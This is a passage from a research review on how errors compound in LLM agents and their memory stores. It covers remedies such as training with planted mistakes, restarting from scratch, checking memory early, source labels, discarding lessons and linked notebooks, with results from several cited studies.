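| Broad knowledge: Qwen3-4B | 65.7 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 62.7 |

On questions about motives, the two Qwen models recovered 80% to 90% of their loss. Gemma ended above its original score, so it must have learned something about answering such questions as well as about ignoring errors. On the broad knowledge test, however, Qwen2.5 recovered none of its 28-point loss and Gemma recovered a little under half. Qwen3 had hardly lost anything on that test and ended slightly lower.

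Training with planted mistakes may have partly taught Gemma to reject whatever answer it was shown. On graduate-level science questions, the trained model scored 33.8% after three wrong answers but only 14.1% on a first attempt. Each question has four options, so a model that avoided the planted answer and guessed among the rest would score 33.3%. The Qwen models scored only 22% and 18% in the same test, so they evidently did not rely on this strategy. Nam and colleagues don't report how any of the trained models respond when an earlier answer is correct.

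The training also helped little with mistakes the models made themselves. When the models attempted the same problem three times, planted-error training beat ordinary reinforcement learning by two points or less in five of six comparisons, and by eight in the sixth.

### Teaching a model to start again

Some models are still influenced by a draft after rejecting it, so Cheng and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh. They built 80,000 training examples. In half, the model checked a wrong draft, rejected it and solved the problem without referring to it again. In the other half, it checked a correct draft, accepted it and reused the answer. The second half was meant to keep the model from learning to ignore all drafts.

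| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 67% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 22% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 18% |

The training's one large gain was on a set of only ten problems. Where the two can be compared, leaving out the instruction to check the draft worked at least as well as the training. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored 41% on AIME 2024 and 42% on HMMT 2025. The training may therefore have largely repaired damage caused by the prompt.

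The training usually helped the model act on its own judgment of the draft. Among runs where it had correctly rejected the draft, its score rose from 28.5% to 53% on AIME 2024 and improved in both HMMT competitions, but fell from 43% to 39% on AIME 2025.

### Why early checks of a memory store work better

A checked fact helps more in a small memory store than in a large one. Chen and colleagues showed this with stores that started with nine false records out of ten. The software saved the true figure in place of the model's answer at some of the 150 steps, either at the start of the run, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows how many of 15 runs ended in capture.

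| True records added | At the start | At even intervals | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 45 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

With no true records added, seven runs ended in capture. Five checks at the start therefore prevented more captures than 45 at the end, which made no difference. A gap of one run means little, but the schedules ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the 15-record test with 220 runs per schedule.

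The reason is partly arithmetic. Adding one true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). If the software immediately adds 15 true records to the original ten, nine of which are false, the false share drops from 90% to 36%. If it adds them when the store has 145 records, 90% of them still false, the share drops only to about 82%.

Early checks also change what the agent writes next. When 36% of the records are false, most of those the agent retrieves are true, so most models will usually add another true one. Late checks leave few steps for this to happen, and by then the agent has already given its false answers.

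For a research agent, "early" would mean soon after it first writes a note on a question, since each question starts with its own small set of notes. Singh and Pawar's results also favor early checks, because far fewer planted errors survived checks at each handoff than survived a single check at the end. The checks in Chen and colleagues' experiment were always right, but a real check can add another false record, which would do the most harm when the store is new.

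### Agreement and source labels

An agent could also save a new note only if it agrees with most of what the store already contains. This rule helped or did no harm in all five models when the stores started 10% false. When they started 90% false, the false share rose to an average of 99.3% in every model, almost exactly the highest share possible.

The rule treats agreement as evidence of truth. If nine of ten records about the footbridge give 2018 as the closing year, the rule rejects a note with the correct year, 2016, and accepts another with 2018. Without the rule, some models gave enough correct answers to eventually outnumber the false records. The rule rejected those answers, so false records remained the majority for good and bad models alike.

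Requiring a new note to agree with earlier ones has a similar weakness to memory echo, since copies of one mistake agree with each other. Chen and colleagues think that a system like MEMGUARD, which keeps different kinds of notes apart, could avoid the problem by changing which notes a new one has to agree with, but they did not test this.

Another trial labelled records by source. The labels did no harm in mostly true stores, but they did not reliably reduce capture in mostly false ones. They changed the outcome only when they were correlated with truth. A label such as "written by the agent" does not help if the agent's notes are false about as often as the records it copied them from. A label that distinguishes "read in the inspection report" from "inferred from a file name" could be much more useful, because the report is a better source than the file name. Even so, strengthening the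 correlation between label and truth did not steadily increase the benefit in any of the five models.

In the last of the four trials, the agent's previous answer replaced one retrieved record in the context. This mostly helped when the store held few false records, although the result was less consistent across repeated runs, and it had no clear effect when most records were false. That is unsurprising, because the previous answer came from the same loop and added no outside evidence.

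### Keeping the record and discarding the lesson

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores what happened but not what the agent concluded from it. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar past tasks and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance, which may describe actions that worked, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options according to how well each did on similar tasks. After the task, the system saves the new trajectory and its outcome and deletes the guidance.

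The researchers tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, they froze the memory and measured success on new tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |

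Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls per task on average, partly because it sometimes skipped writing guidance. But its lead over the other designs cannot be attributed to discarding lessons alone, because it was also the only design with the selector.

A narrower comparison varied only whether the system deleted the guidance after use or stored it for later. Deleting it raised success in all four pairings of model and benchmark. The Llama model gained 28 points on household chores and 12 on shopping, while Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 3 and 7. Qwen's gains are less certain because a slight change in how quickly the selector discounted old results lowered that model's success by about nine points on each benchmark.

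These results are good evidence against storing every lesson, but they don't show that the harm came from false ones. A lesson can be true of the task that produced it but bad advice for the next one, or it can displace a more useful record. To attribute the gain to reduced snowballing, researchers would have to sort the stored lessons into true and false ones and remove each kind separately.

The design also leaves a way for errors to return, because the agent may derive a deleted rule again from the trajectories it keeps.

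### Review before storage and correction afterward

Instead of discarding all lessons, a system can have someone else review them before storing them. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the system that did this had the fewest self-confirmation traps, 5% compared with 22% for direct storage. The systems also differed in other ways, so the review may not account for the whole difference.

The likely benefit per lesson is modest. A trap raised the chance of repeating the original mistake by 20 percentage points. If an agent used each stored lesson once on a relevant task, this reduction in traps would therefore prevent three or four repeated mistakes per 100 lessons. The benefit would be larger for lessons the agent retrieves many times.

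A correction to a false note in the store has to reach the note's copies as well, or memory echo can outweigh it. If each note recorded which earlier notes it came from, software could follow those links and withdraw every version together, though any unlinked paraphrase would remain. In the memory-echo experiment, removing all the copies could recover at most about 30 to 34 points of accuracy.

A system can also avoid committing to one version. Liao and others, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, store each candidate conclusion separately with a probability and retrieve the candidates together. For the footbridge, the agent would retrieve both 2016 and 2018, each with its probability. A recovery rule could then use this belief state, for example by requiring the agent to reopen the inspection report whenever two dates are plausible.

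The probabilities depend on how the system counts evidence. Liao and others use a rule called Noisy-OR. In its standard form, it combines several independent pieces of support, with strengths *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, as

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If each of five notes gives 2018 a strength of 0.3, the combined probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This is reasonable if the notes come from five sources, but if all five repeat one misreading, the probability should have stayed at 30%. Chen and colleagues don't know whether a growing majority of false records would overwhelm this kind of memory, as it did their own. They describe testing this as the next experiment requiring the fewest resources.

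### Notebooks with struck-out entries

Laboratory scientists traditionally strike out a mistaken entry so that it remains legible, and write the correction beside it. A research agent could do the same in a file. Each claim would link to the passage or data that supports it, and each correction would give the reason and list the later claims that depended on the mistaken one. In the footbridge project, the correction to "closed in 2018" would list "shut for three years" and the invented repairs for review.

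There appears to be no controlled test of whether such a notebook reduces snowballing. A notebook should make errors easier to trace, but the struck-out entries may still influence an agent that rereads them, as drafts labelled wrong did in *Contextual Drag*. Keeping those entries in the file for auditors but out of the agent's context would therefore be safer, unless the agent needs to know what it has already tried.

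The links also have to lead to original evidence. If one note could serve as evidence for another, the notebook would make false answers look well supported, as citations to altered notes did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

A test could give two groups of agents the same projects and the same early error, with a linked notebook for one group and ordinary notes for the other. Researchers would count both new and repeated errors. Adding a third group with links but no struck-out entries would show whether keeping old mistakes visible does harm.

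### What a fresh start throws away

Every remedy that removes old text risks removing something true. The best measurement comes from Li and colleagues' experiment with finished conversations. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, blanking out the model's earlier replies repaired 50.9% of the failures but spoiled 14.7% of the successes. At those rates, deleting earlier replies pays off only if more than about 22% of the final answers would otherwise be wrong:

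0.147 / (0.147 + 0.509) ≈ 0.22.

The conversations in the experiment failed 31% of the time, so deletion helped overall, but it would do more harm than good for an agent that is usually right. The threshold is only approximate because both rates include chance variation between runs. It would also differ for other kinds of work, such as programming, where deletion lowered scores on average.

Training a model to doubt its earlier work has a similar drawback. After learning to start afresh, GPT-OSS-20B did notably worse than before when given a correct draft, even though half of its training examples showed it accepting correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between resisting errors and using good material, so they don't yet recommend the method for general use.

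How much an agent loses by starting again also depends on what it has to redo. The footbridge agent can reopen the inspection report in seconds, so it loses little by discarding a doubtful date. If the doubtful result came from a week of experiments, starting again would mean repeating them, so it makes more sense to check the step that produced the result.
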